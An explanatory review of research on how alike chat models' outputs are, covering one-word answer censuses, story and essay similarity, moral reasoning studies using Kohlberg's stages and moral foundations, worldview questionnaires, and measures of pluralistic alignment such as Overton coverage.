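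All 23 models in this study are open-weight (anyone can download them), and none is among the most capable systems. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Its human stories came from a Reddit forum where amateurs write fiction in response to prompts. It used only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, to keep writers from influencing one another.

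One study compared stories in threes rather than scoring similarity directly. A judge read a reference story and two candidates, then chose the candidate with the more similar narrative. By chance, each candidate would win half the time. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate won 80% to 90% of the time for nearly all of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate came from people, the human candidate won only 30.8% of the time.

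An automated method made most of the judgments. It reduced each story to its themes, actions and outcomes, then compared the embeddings of those elements. It agreed with human judges on 82% of a test sample, and the human judges agreed with each other on 86%.

A human story usually resembles a model's story more than it resembles another human's. D K and Hatzel suggest that the models converge on a kind of average story. The centre of a circle is closer to every point on the edge than most of those points are to one another. An average story can likewise be fairly close to each human story while the human stories are far apart, so someone who reads a single model story may notice nothing unusual about it.

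Teaching materials show a similar pattern. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares six models with human authors. The models' mathematics problems were 41% to 112% more alike than the human ones, and their feedback on essays was 27% to 50% more alike. Masking superficial variation in the feedback widened the gap to between 48% and 59%, so more of the models' variety than of people's was superficial. The models also overused kinds of comment that were already common. Corrections made up 56% of the models' comments, compared with 25% of human comments, while questions to the student were rare among people and even rarer among the models.

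*emb-diversity* (2026) pools roughly 800 essays by people and the same number by models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between essays was almost the same, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Essays on different topics are far apart in meaning whoever writes them, so pooling the topics can hide repetition within each one. The style result is more informative because it suggests that models write in much the same manner whatever the topic. We should expect this under template collapse, although a style score does not measure the order of an essay's moves.

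### Counting answers

Some researchers count how many different answers a model gives instead of scoring similarity. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, including "Tell me a riddle" and requests from real users. They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably still benefit from seeing the other. To apply this rule at scale, they labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of new pairs.

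These scores are out of date, since the models are from early 2025 or before. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Small models did better, and the smallest Llama averaged 6.74. Zhang and colleagues also wrote eight answers of their own to each of 100 prompts. Although they all worked or studied at the same university, their answers were more varied than most of the models' answers.

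Variety is worthless if the extra answers are bad, so the benchmark also has a score that includes quality:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × (n₁u₁ + p·n₂u₂ + p²·n₃u₃ + … + pᵏ⁻¹·nₖuₖ)

Here k is the number of answers, u is the quality of an answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and n is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer is p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 0.224 × 10, or about 2.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.36 and GPT-4o scored 3.27. So these models added little after the first answer for a user who wanted alternatives.

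The classifier is itself a model and makes mistakes. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids using a classifier by asking for answers that a program can match exactly. The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models, and the October version covers 105, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model answered 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only," eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1.0 and without a system prompt.

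In the tree category, 95% of all answers were "oak", although hundreds of other trees would also have been correct. The most common tool was a hammer (95%) and the most common flower a rose (92%). One word made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and the most common answer made up 58% in the median category. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

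The one-word format did not create these favourites. Oak still led with 95% when Parikh let the models answer freely. Some favourites among people's names did change, such as the most common painter, who was Picasso in one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh in free ones.

Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given what all the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂ [(c + 1)/(N + V)]

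Here c is how often the other models gave the same answer, N is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other models give 832 answers about trees, naming ten kinds in all, and 790 of those answers are "oak". Another "oak" has a surprisal of about 0.1 bits, and a tree that no other model named has about 9.7. Average scores across all categories range from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 1.24 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 1.98. Each additional bit means the other models give such answers half as often.

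The census also measures how similar the answers to a single question are. In eight attempts at the same prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol gave an average of 1.7 different answers and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 1.5. When models don't give the most common answer, they also tend to agree on the alternative. For condiments, the most common answer was ketchup, and 91% of the other answers were mustard.

Parikh compared the July answers of 41 models with their answers in September and October. The average difference was 0.031, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Two random halves of the same answers differed by 0.028, which is the noise floor, or the difference that would appear by chance if nothing had changed. The models' collective choices had therefore hardly moved in three months, so the favourites are not an accident of one day's sampling.

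The census also suggests that models don't just pick common words. If they chose among the observed answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, the favourite in each category would take 12% of the answers on average, but it takes 63%. The favourite is the answer most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the models named it 4 times in 828 answers about vegetables.

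For a human baseline, Parikh used an older psychological study in which American students listed examples of categories. In the 20 categories that both studies covered, the most common first answer made up 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models'. For example, 31% of the students named oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories.

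Parikh also gave each model a single vote, since each student had only one first answer. In the 14 categories that allow this comparison, the models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally popular answers would be, and the students' were as varied as 8.9. The models and the students had the same favourite in 5 of these categories, so the models do not simply exaggerate human favourites.

The students are an imperfect baseline because they answered around 2004, listed several examples instead of choosing one, and all lived in the same country. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. People from around the world would probably have given much more varied answers than the students did.

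### Whether newer models differ

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. On a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, it fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The direction was the same in all 1,000 recalculations with different selections of models, but the change of 0.02 in three years on the *Artificial Hivemind* requests is very small. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per model and prompt, and no human answers.

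In the one-word answers, later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tend to be closer to the consensus than earlier ones, while several of the newest Claude models are further from it than their predecessors. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing only models of the same tier, with small models separated from flagships. The problem therefore persists in newer models, but there is only weak evidence that it is getting worse for ordinary requests.

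It is well established that chat models' answers to open prompts in general are more alike than different people's answers. Human judges and exact matching give the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on embeddings. The size of the difference is much less certain. Davey and colleagues found a modest difference when they compared different models with different people on ordinary requests. The difference was large for one-word answers, where a single word can make up nearly all the responses.

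None of these prompt collections was designed around philosophical questions, and most of the measures ignore the order in which an answer makes its points. The most common answer may also take a smaller share when a question involves values. When Parikh asked for a virtue, the most common answer was honesty, at only 23%, one of the lowest shares for a top answer in the census.

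## What models say on philosophical and moral questions

The evidence suggests that chat models' answers to moral questions are alike mainly in how they are written and what reasons they give. The models' verdicts also seem to agree more often than people's do, but they still differ on many questions.

There is little direct evidence. A good test would have many models write repeatedly about free will or the good life, and compare their essays with human ones in structure and position. Nobody seems to have published one. The debate essays that Kim, Chang and colleagues collected come close, but they concern public controversies. Most researchers use questionnaires or short dilemmas, in which a model picks an option and a program counts the answers. These methods can show whether models agree, but they leave out the hedges, lists and closing questions that make up the template.

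### Free-form answers

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) let models answer in their own words. The eight models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Seven prompts, such as "How do you process issues of morality?", concerned the model's own ethics. The rest of the test was five standard dilemmas. In one, the model has to choose which of nine people to leave off a lifeboat that holds eight. In another, it has to divide $100 with a second player, who can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

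The answers often began with the qualification that the dilemma has no universally accepted solution, that the model has no personal preferences, or that the context could change the judgement. They then compared several ethical theories, and many ended by asking what the user thought or whether the answer had left something out. These three parts make up nearly the whole template. When the researchers insisted on a choice, the models almost always made one, and they usually defended it when challenged. In these forced choices, the models differed in how readily they decided and in how much weight they gave to rules, outcomes and the duties that come with a role.

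These descriptions come without counts, and no people answered the same prompts. The researchers also asked the models to analyze each dilemma before choosing, which encourages a survey of considerations. The study is therefore good evidence that the template occurs in models from several companies, but it doesn't show how often.

The best quantitative evidence of a template comes from research on emotional support. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to distressed people's Reddit posts. They labelled the passages of each reply using a list of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the person's situation, validating feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. They then looked for a pattern that fitted as many of the resulting sequences of tactics as possible.

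The short version of the pattern has four parts:

1. an optional expression of feeling
2. any mixture of paraphrase and validation
3. an optional expression of feeling or encouragement
4. any mixture of advice, information and paraphrase

The template fitted 88% to 92% of replies from each of three 2024 models. A longer version fitted 83% to 90% of replies and accounted for most of the text in them. It fitted 60% to 83% of replies in a separate sample.

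The short pattern also fitted 61% of replies by people with a background in psychology, so much of the order comes from the task of comforting someone. The researchers based the pattern on the models' replies, which would also make it fit people less well. Even so, models from three companies used much the same sequence, and raters judged their replies more empathic than the human ones.

Few of these replies contained a question. In the first sample, about 1% to 11% did, depending on the model. Neuman and colleagues, by contrast, often saw a closing question in answers about ethics. This difference suggests that the template depends at least partly on the kind of request, although the two studies used different models and the replies about distress had a word limit.

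### Kohlberg's stages

A shared layout matters more if the arguments are also alike. Qiu and colleagues found that models' answers to open-ended requests in general had similar content in different words, for every type of question they tested, including requests for alternative perspectives. One way to compare arguments on moral questions is to classify the kind of reason each answer gives.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz, who cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life, should steal it. He sorted the reasons people gave, whichever verdict they reached, into six stages that he believed people pass through in order.

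Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, applied the stages to 13 chat models. Their six dilemmas were the Heinz case, the trolley problem, a lifeboat, a doctor who must decide whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. They presented each dilemma in three ways: as a direct question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three answers each time and used another language model to assign a stage to each answer.

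| Stage | What the reason appeals to | Models' answers | People, in the study's reference table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience and avoiding punishment | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest and exchange | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | The expectations of other people | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | Law, duty and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | Rights and the social contract | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | about 5% |

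The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. It varied slightly more between prompts, from 5.20 for the direct question to 5.61 for the moral philosopher prompt, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Kasat and colleagues interpret this as "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning it normally expresses, and say that proving this would require evidence from inside the models.

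### Testing the ventriloquism hypothesis

One difficulty is that textbooks discuss the Heinz and trolley dilemmas at length, mostly in terms of rights and principles, so a model trained on them will tend to answer that way. An ethics lecturer would do the same, and we wouldn't conclude that the lecturer can't reason. A fairer test would use new dilemmas and compare the models' answers with considered answers written by people.

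The human figures are also rough. Kasat and colleagues attribute them to the Moral Machine experiment and the wider literature on moral development. But the Moral Machine experiment asked people which lives a self-driving car should spare and did not sort their reasons into stages. The round numbers in the table are best read as an estimate that most adults reason at about stage 4.

A language model also assigned the stages, and it may favor the kind of language that models produce. Three different judges gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they could still have disagreed on individual answers. The researchers did not check the labels against human ones. The researchers acknowledge a related circularity, since the highest stages closely resemble what preference training rewards.

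Even the 86% is uncertain, because the same paper's breakdown by model suggests a higher figure. In that breakdown, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o gave answers below stage 5, each in about 11% of its answers. If every model gave the same number of answers, about 98% of all answers would fall in the top two stages. Either figure supports the claim that the models mostly use the language of rights and principles.

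The study cannot show where this language comes from, because it apparently includes no base models. The models in its "Base-RLHF" group are ordinary chat models that have already gone through post-training. The type of training had no significant effect on the stage (p = 0.065). Kasat and colleagues offer a programming model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a partial control because, they say, it had less moral training and scored lower. Its vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. Pretraining text could explain the results just as well as preference training does.

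Kasat and colleagues also overstate the similarity when they call the answers to different dilemmas "logically indistinguishable". An argument about a patient's right to know and an argument about the value of a life can both count as stage 5. When nearly all answers fall into two neighbouring categories, the average cannot vary much, however much the arguments differ.

### The values behind the reasons

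*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that models give a narrow range of reasons, because it uses a real human sample. The researchers started with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, for example by not paying for a brother's graduate school. They used a model to rewrite the posts as neutral dilemmas. To reduce the chance that models would recall the forum's verdicts, they kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts that a model never recognised as coming from the forum.

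This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each. The researchers asked ten models for as many judgements as people had given and used a classifier to extract the moral values from each justification. They then grouped the values under 60 headings.

The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both groups, so the models draw on common human values, but they mention these far more often than people do and seldom mention others.

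The researchers also measured how varied the values were within each dilemma, using entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. This gap looks much smaller than the one in the pooled figures, probably because people bring up different values for different dilemmas, while models return to autonomy, care and well-being in many of them. If so, the models' reasons show across-question similarity. However, the two measures aren't directly comparable, and nobody has estimated the mutual information between dilemmas and values.

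Reddit commenters may also write more loosely and personally than someone giving formal advice, which would make their values more varied. The classifier that found the values was itself a language model, although its developers had validated it extensively against human annotations.

### Whether the reasons match the choices

In Kasat and colleagues' data, the models' choices varied between dilemmas, though the stage of their reasons did not. The models nearly always chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and nearly always followed it in the doctor's case. The lifeboat and Heinz cases fell in between. This variation counts against template collapse in stance, but it doesn't show that the models reasoned their way to these verdicts, because they could have learned the usual answers to famous cases.

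Kasat and colleagues are more concerned about what they call moral decoupling, in which models gave reasons from stages 5 and 6 for actions that the researchers consider typical of stages 3 and 4. Some models did this. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Overall, the association between reasons and actions was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), so for most models they broadly matched.

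A mismatch of this kind is probably not a contradiction. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and reasons at the same stage can support either action. At stage 4, someone might say that Heinz must obey the law, or that a husband has a duty to save his wife. At stage 5, someone might say that the right to life outweighs the right to property, or that nobody may override another person's rights without a fair process. Kasat and colleagues expect high-stage reasons to go with breaking the rule. By that standard, a doctor who respects a patient's autonomy and therefore refuses to deceive the patient would look inconsistent.

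A clearer test would look for answers whose reasons support the action the model rejected, such as one that argues that life matters more than property and then tells Heinz not to steal. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which the more impressive-sounding answer is wrong. The result would also matter for safety, since people may rely on a model's stated reasons to predict its behaviour.

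### Where verdicts agree and where they differ

Disagreement between models is easiest to see when they have to answer yes or no. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from six companies on 27 dilemmas from a website of absurd trolley problems, where visitors vote on what to do. They told the models to answer "without evasion". Their comparison lists 15 versions because some models appear both with and without reasoning.

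All 15 models gave the same verdict on about 11 of the 27 dilemmas, and all but one agreed on three more. They were more divided on the rest. They split eight to seven on a case involving five sentient robots, and four would have diverted a trolley heading for a good citizen so that it killed a criminal instead.

This may look like a lot of disagreement, but a group of people would have disagreed more. In the original trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other, 73% of about 15 million votes favoured pulling the lever. If we picked 15 voters at random, the chance that all of them had voted the same way would be

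0.73¹⁵ + 0.27¹⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 1%. Even on a question where 85% of voters agree, the chance is only about 9%. So 15 random voters would seldom be unanimous, while the models were unanimous on about two dilemmas in five.

The models sometimes disagreed with most voters. All 15 model versions answered that they would sacrifice themselves to save five people, but only 38% of voters did. Three quarters of voters would kill a stranger to save their best friend, but only two of the 15 models gave that answer.

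The comparison has limits. Visitors to a humorous website may not vote seriously, and answers from models made by the same company are not independent. All of the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Each model answered only once per framing, so some of the splits could be chance differences between runs.

### A survey of worldviews

A newer study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the same questionnaire ten times each to reduce the effect of chance. Its 42 questions covered human nature, knowledge, morality, society and the universe, and offered 119 positions in all. The researchers shuffled the options each time and asked for a short justification with each choice.

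The models were unanimous on 53 of the 119 positions, meaning that either every model chose the position every time or none ever did. This measure can overstate agreement, because it counts cases where every model rejects a position that hardly anyone would choose, such as the view that human efforts to change the world are largely futile.

The shared answers add up to a recognisable outlook:

- Human nature is complex, both rational and irrational, and shaped by biology and environment.
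- The highest state of consciousness goes beyond the individual self.
- All groups of people are equal in worth, and individuals depend on one another.
- Political and economic systems are unjust.
- Cooperation works better than competition, and humanity should live in harmony with nature.
- Life is worth affirming.

Some of these are matters of real dispute. Many people think that competition drives progress, or that their society's institutions are broadly fair.

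The models differed most on whether morality has a source beyond human beings, whether the group should take priority over the individual, and whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge. They also differed on whether mechanisms are the best way to explain things, and on whether prayer, ritual or magic can bring about change. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, ever prioritized the group over the individual.

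Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, and two different models did so on 22%. Switching to another company's model therefore adds fairly little to the variation between runs. Consistency varied by model, with Claude Opus 5's answers differing between runs on 5% of questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 21%.

This questionnaire has no human norms, so we cannot say whether eight people would have agreed on fewer positions. But the researchers also used a shorter inventory, completed by 5,171 adults, that measures how far someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (having intentions). The models scored lower than people on average on all four scales and differed less from one another than people do. This is fairly direct evidence of a shared stance, although the human sample was self-selected and mostly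 American.

Post-training may explain part of the difference. The base model of Llama 3.1 70B scored within or close to the human range, and its chat version scored lower on three of the four scales. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that removing the effect of safety training from three open models moved their answers to 95 social survey questions closer to the distribution of human answers.

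### What a questionnaire leaves out

Survey items are a poor substitute for essays on these subjects. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' question about free will offers two options, that "free will is real, at least for some behaviors" and that "all behavior is determined". A compatibilist who believes in determinism would accept both but may select only one, whereas an essay could explain why they are compatible. The questionnaire would count two models as agreeing if they chose the same option for opposite reasons, and two compatibilists as disagreeing if they chose different options.

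The format can also determine whether a model takes a position at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions in fresh conversations, but declined to answer any of them after a 60-message dialogue between two copies of the model. In one reply, it said it had no grounds for confidently defending positions on "deeply contested questions".

Instructions placed before the question can also change the answers, so the shared outlook is a default. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the sentence "You are a philosopher" changed few answers, while describing the model as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed considerably more. A 171-word text about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the positions.

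Models may name different virtues when asked an open question and still make the same trade-offs when asked to choose. Those in the one-word census named a variety of virtues, but Parikh also cites a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on which models rank outcomes almost identically when they have to choose between them.

### Differences between companies

Models can lean the same way overall and still weigh considerations differently. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a theory that traces moral judgements to six concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models rated 116 short scenes from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one scene about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

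Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles, and profiles differed systematically between companies. OpenAI's models were particularly lenient about disloyalty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the average of a representative American sample than the more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were.

But most models differed from that sample in the same direction. They judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Within most companies, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Kirgis calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

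The comparison is also with an average person, so a model can differ from that average and still hold a view that millions of people share. Researchers have to compare the distributions of model and human answers to find out whether models leave out part of the range of human views.

### Compared with the spread of human views

Russo and colleagues made this comparison for verdicts as well as values. For each Reddit dilemma, they measured the difference between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers approve, the difference is 0.30. Among the individual models, OpenAI's came closest to people's judgments, with an average difference of 0.25.

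The models gave each verdict in about the same proportion as people did when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the difference in proportions rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models. On an evenly split dilemma, this means giving one verdict in about 84% of answers and the other in 16%. The more frequent verdict was usually that the behaviour was acceptable. A model that always gave the same verdict would differ by 0.50, so the models had not collapsed completely.

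Pooling the verdicts of different models hardly helped. The average difference was 0.22, and it was still about 0.30 on the most divisive dilemmas. If the models had disagreed with one another as people do, their differences would have largely cancelled out, leaving the pooled verdicts close to an even split. The pooled verdicts were not close to even, so the models must often lean the same way on the cases that divide people. Telling a model to answer as a person of a particular age and gender did not help either.

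Models split on about half of the trolley problems, but their verdicts seem to be more alike on everyday conflicts between friends and relatives, which are closer to what users ask about. The trolley problems are often bizarre, and models may have no settled answer to them.

In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used personas much more specific than an age and a gender. They started with data from 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements about scientific realism. This is the view that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things we cannot perceive, such as electrons. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo, a first-generation ChatGPT model, answer once in the role of each participant. The prompts included details such as field and years of experience for the physicists, and preferred position in the debate for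 the philosophers.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the personas' average ratings differed from the human averages by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the two populations' average views are very similar. They also point out that the ranges of the human and machine ratings overlap considerably, but this is weak evidence of similarity when the human ratings vary so much.

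The personas' ratings varied less than people's. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average, was 14.7 points higher for human physicists than for physicist personas, and 12.2 points higher for human philosophers than for philosopher personas. Human ratings were either scattered across the whole scale or concentrated near one end, while the personas' ratings formed a bell curve, with most fairly close to the average.

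An average can hide this difference. If half of a group rates a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, the average is 50, the same as if everyone chose 50. The philosophers' personas gave more uniform answers than the real philosophers, even though the prompts told the model which position to hold. This result comes from a single old model that gave only numbers, so it is uncertain whether a current model would write equally moderate essays in the same roles.

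## Is a balanced survey of positions a loss of variety?

So far, variety has meant differences between answers. But a single answer that sets out several positions also contains variety, which comparing repeated answers does not measure. A model that gives the same survey every time may therefore look more limited than it is.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. They count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or if a large part of the population would accept it. The reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

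- A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as the members of some chosen population do.
- It has Overton pluralism if its response includes every answer in the Overton window.
- It has steerable pluralism, or steerability, if it can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user specifies.

These aims can conflict. When asked about free will, few people give a neutral list of every position, so a model that always does so won't match the distribution of answers in any ordinary population. Distributional pluralism also requires someone to choose the population, and philosophers, Americans and internet users would give different results. Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open questions, nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

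### Two models on free will

Compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if prior causes determine every event, has two main rivals. Libertarians about free will think that people are free and that prior causes do not determine all their choices. Hard determinists think that prior causes do determine them, so nobody is free. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of philosophers are compatibilists and 20% hold each of the other views.

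One imaginary model defends a single position in each answer and picks it in these proportions. Another sets out all three positions every time.

| | Defends one position | Sets out all three |
|---|---|---|
| Positions in each answer | 1 | 3 |
| Entropy of stance over repeated answers | 1.37 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance that two answers take the same stance | 44% | 100% |
| Average number of answers a reader needs to meet all three positions | 7.7 | 1 |

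By the measures in the middle two rows, the model that gives surveys has collapsed completely. But someone who asks it once learns about three positions, while someone who asks the other model once learns about one and may not find out that the others exist. This is a serious argument for the survey, since most users read only one answer.

The model that argues for one position per answer has advantages too. It can use the whole answer to develop that case and reply to objections, whereas a survey of the same length has to split the space among three positions. Different users also get different arguments, which they can discuss with each other, while everyone who reads the survey gets the same account.

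### What happened to Llama 2's answers

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that surveys make up for lost variety. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base model of Llama 2, from 2023, with its chat version. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics that could be answered yes or no, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. They drew five answers per question and measured word overlap, the share of the distinct word stems in two answers that occur in both. GPT-4 rated how helpful the answers were.

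| | Base model | Chat model | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions: word overlap | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Controversial questions: length (base model = 1) | 1 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| Controversial questions: helpfulness, out of 5 | 2.21 | 4.78 | 4.37 |
| Open-ended questions: word overlap | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Open-ended questions: length (base model = 1) | 1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Open-ended questions: helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.08 | 4.94 | 4.90 |

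The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, but also much longer and better. To find out what they left out, the researchers had GPT-4 judge how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered. On the open-ended questions, the base answers with the most uncovered content were mostly unhelpful. The researchers also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while the chat model answered "both" much more often and was more consistent from one answer to the next.

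Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the lost variety was either irrelevant or low-quality text, or content that the model now combines in a single answer. They describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which views vary across answers, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers several reasonable views.

The researchers also tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model without further training. When the prompt contained example exchanges and a summary of the chat model's answer, the best of five attempts was about as close to that answer as the chat model's own answers were to each other. This is a generous test because the summary gave away much of the content, but the result suggests that the base model could already produce survey-like answers and that post-training made them the usual ones.

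The evidence for the exchange is weaker than the evidence for the shift to "both". GPT-4, itself a chat model, judged which answers were helpful. If it favored balanced answers, it would have rated good one-sided arguments lower, and their loss would have looked like an improvement in quality. The GPT-3.5 results also fit the theory poorly. Its answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but more alike, so similarity doesn't always come with a comparable gain in coverage.

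Some of these questions shouldn't get a balanced answer. A model that presents both sides on dinosaurs and Noah's Ark as equally credible creates a false balance. And when a question permits only one choice, a model can't preserve variety by including several positions in its answer. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and chat models on multiple-choice surveys, and the chat versions were nearly always further from the distribution of human answers. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 in the base model to 0.53 in the chat model, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions.

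### How many views an answer represents

A "both" on a yes-or-no question shows only that an answer contains two views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested whether people with many different views feel represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other matters of value. Each participant took three questions, wrote down an opinion on each, voted on other participants' opinions and rated answers from eight models. The researchers grouped people whose votes followed similar patterns and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5 for how well the answer represents its members:

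coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

On gun control, for example, participants held six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the demand for stricter laws and a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version of the score counts people instead of viewpoints. About 66% of participants held one of those two views, so the same answer would score 0.66.

The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, a little over twice the 0.17 that an answer satisfying exactly one group per question would average. This supports Lake and colleagues' claim that single answers contain several views, but also shows that these answers fall far short of the whole range. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group.

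That last result is odd if coverage means that an answer mentions a view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in large groups. Another possible explanation is that people don't feel represented when their view appears as one item in a list. If so, a low score does not prove that the answer left the view out.

The groups were also small, at about 60 participants per question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them is based on the ratings of about three people.

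Another weakness of scoring coverage alone is that a model can raise its score by listing more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually support. An answer on free will that gave the three standard positions and three that nobody holds would have 100% coverage and 50% validity. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that including one group's view can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read.

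Balanced surveys are also less stable than repeated sampling suggests. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits people's comments into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Coverage fell systematically when the user revealed a belief. So a model that sets out all three positions on free will in every repeated sample may still give a narrower answer to a user who mentions being a hard determinist.

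### Training a model to give surveys

Developers can also train for coverage directly, as Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did with several small models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They rewarded each answer for the share of reference perspectives it matched and, with a smaller weight, for how distinct its own perspectives were. Without the reward for distinctness, one model's answers kept growing longer and more of their perspectives repeated each other, while coverage stayed about the same.

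The trained models improved most on the kind of data they had trained on. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 47.2 there after training, while the untrained version scored 27.3 when simply asked for several perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when asked the same way. On an adapted form of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, training brought Qwen3 almost level with GPT-5.4 (0.428 and 0.441), but both models still missed most viewpoints.

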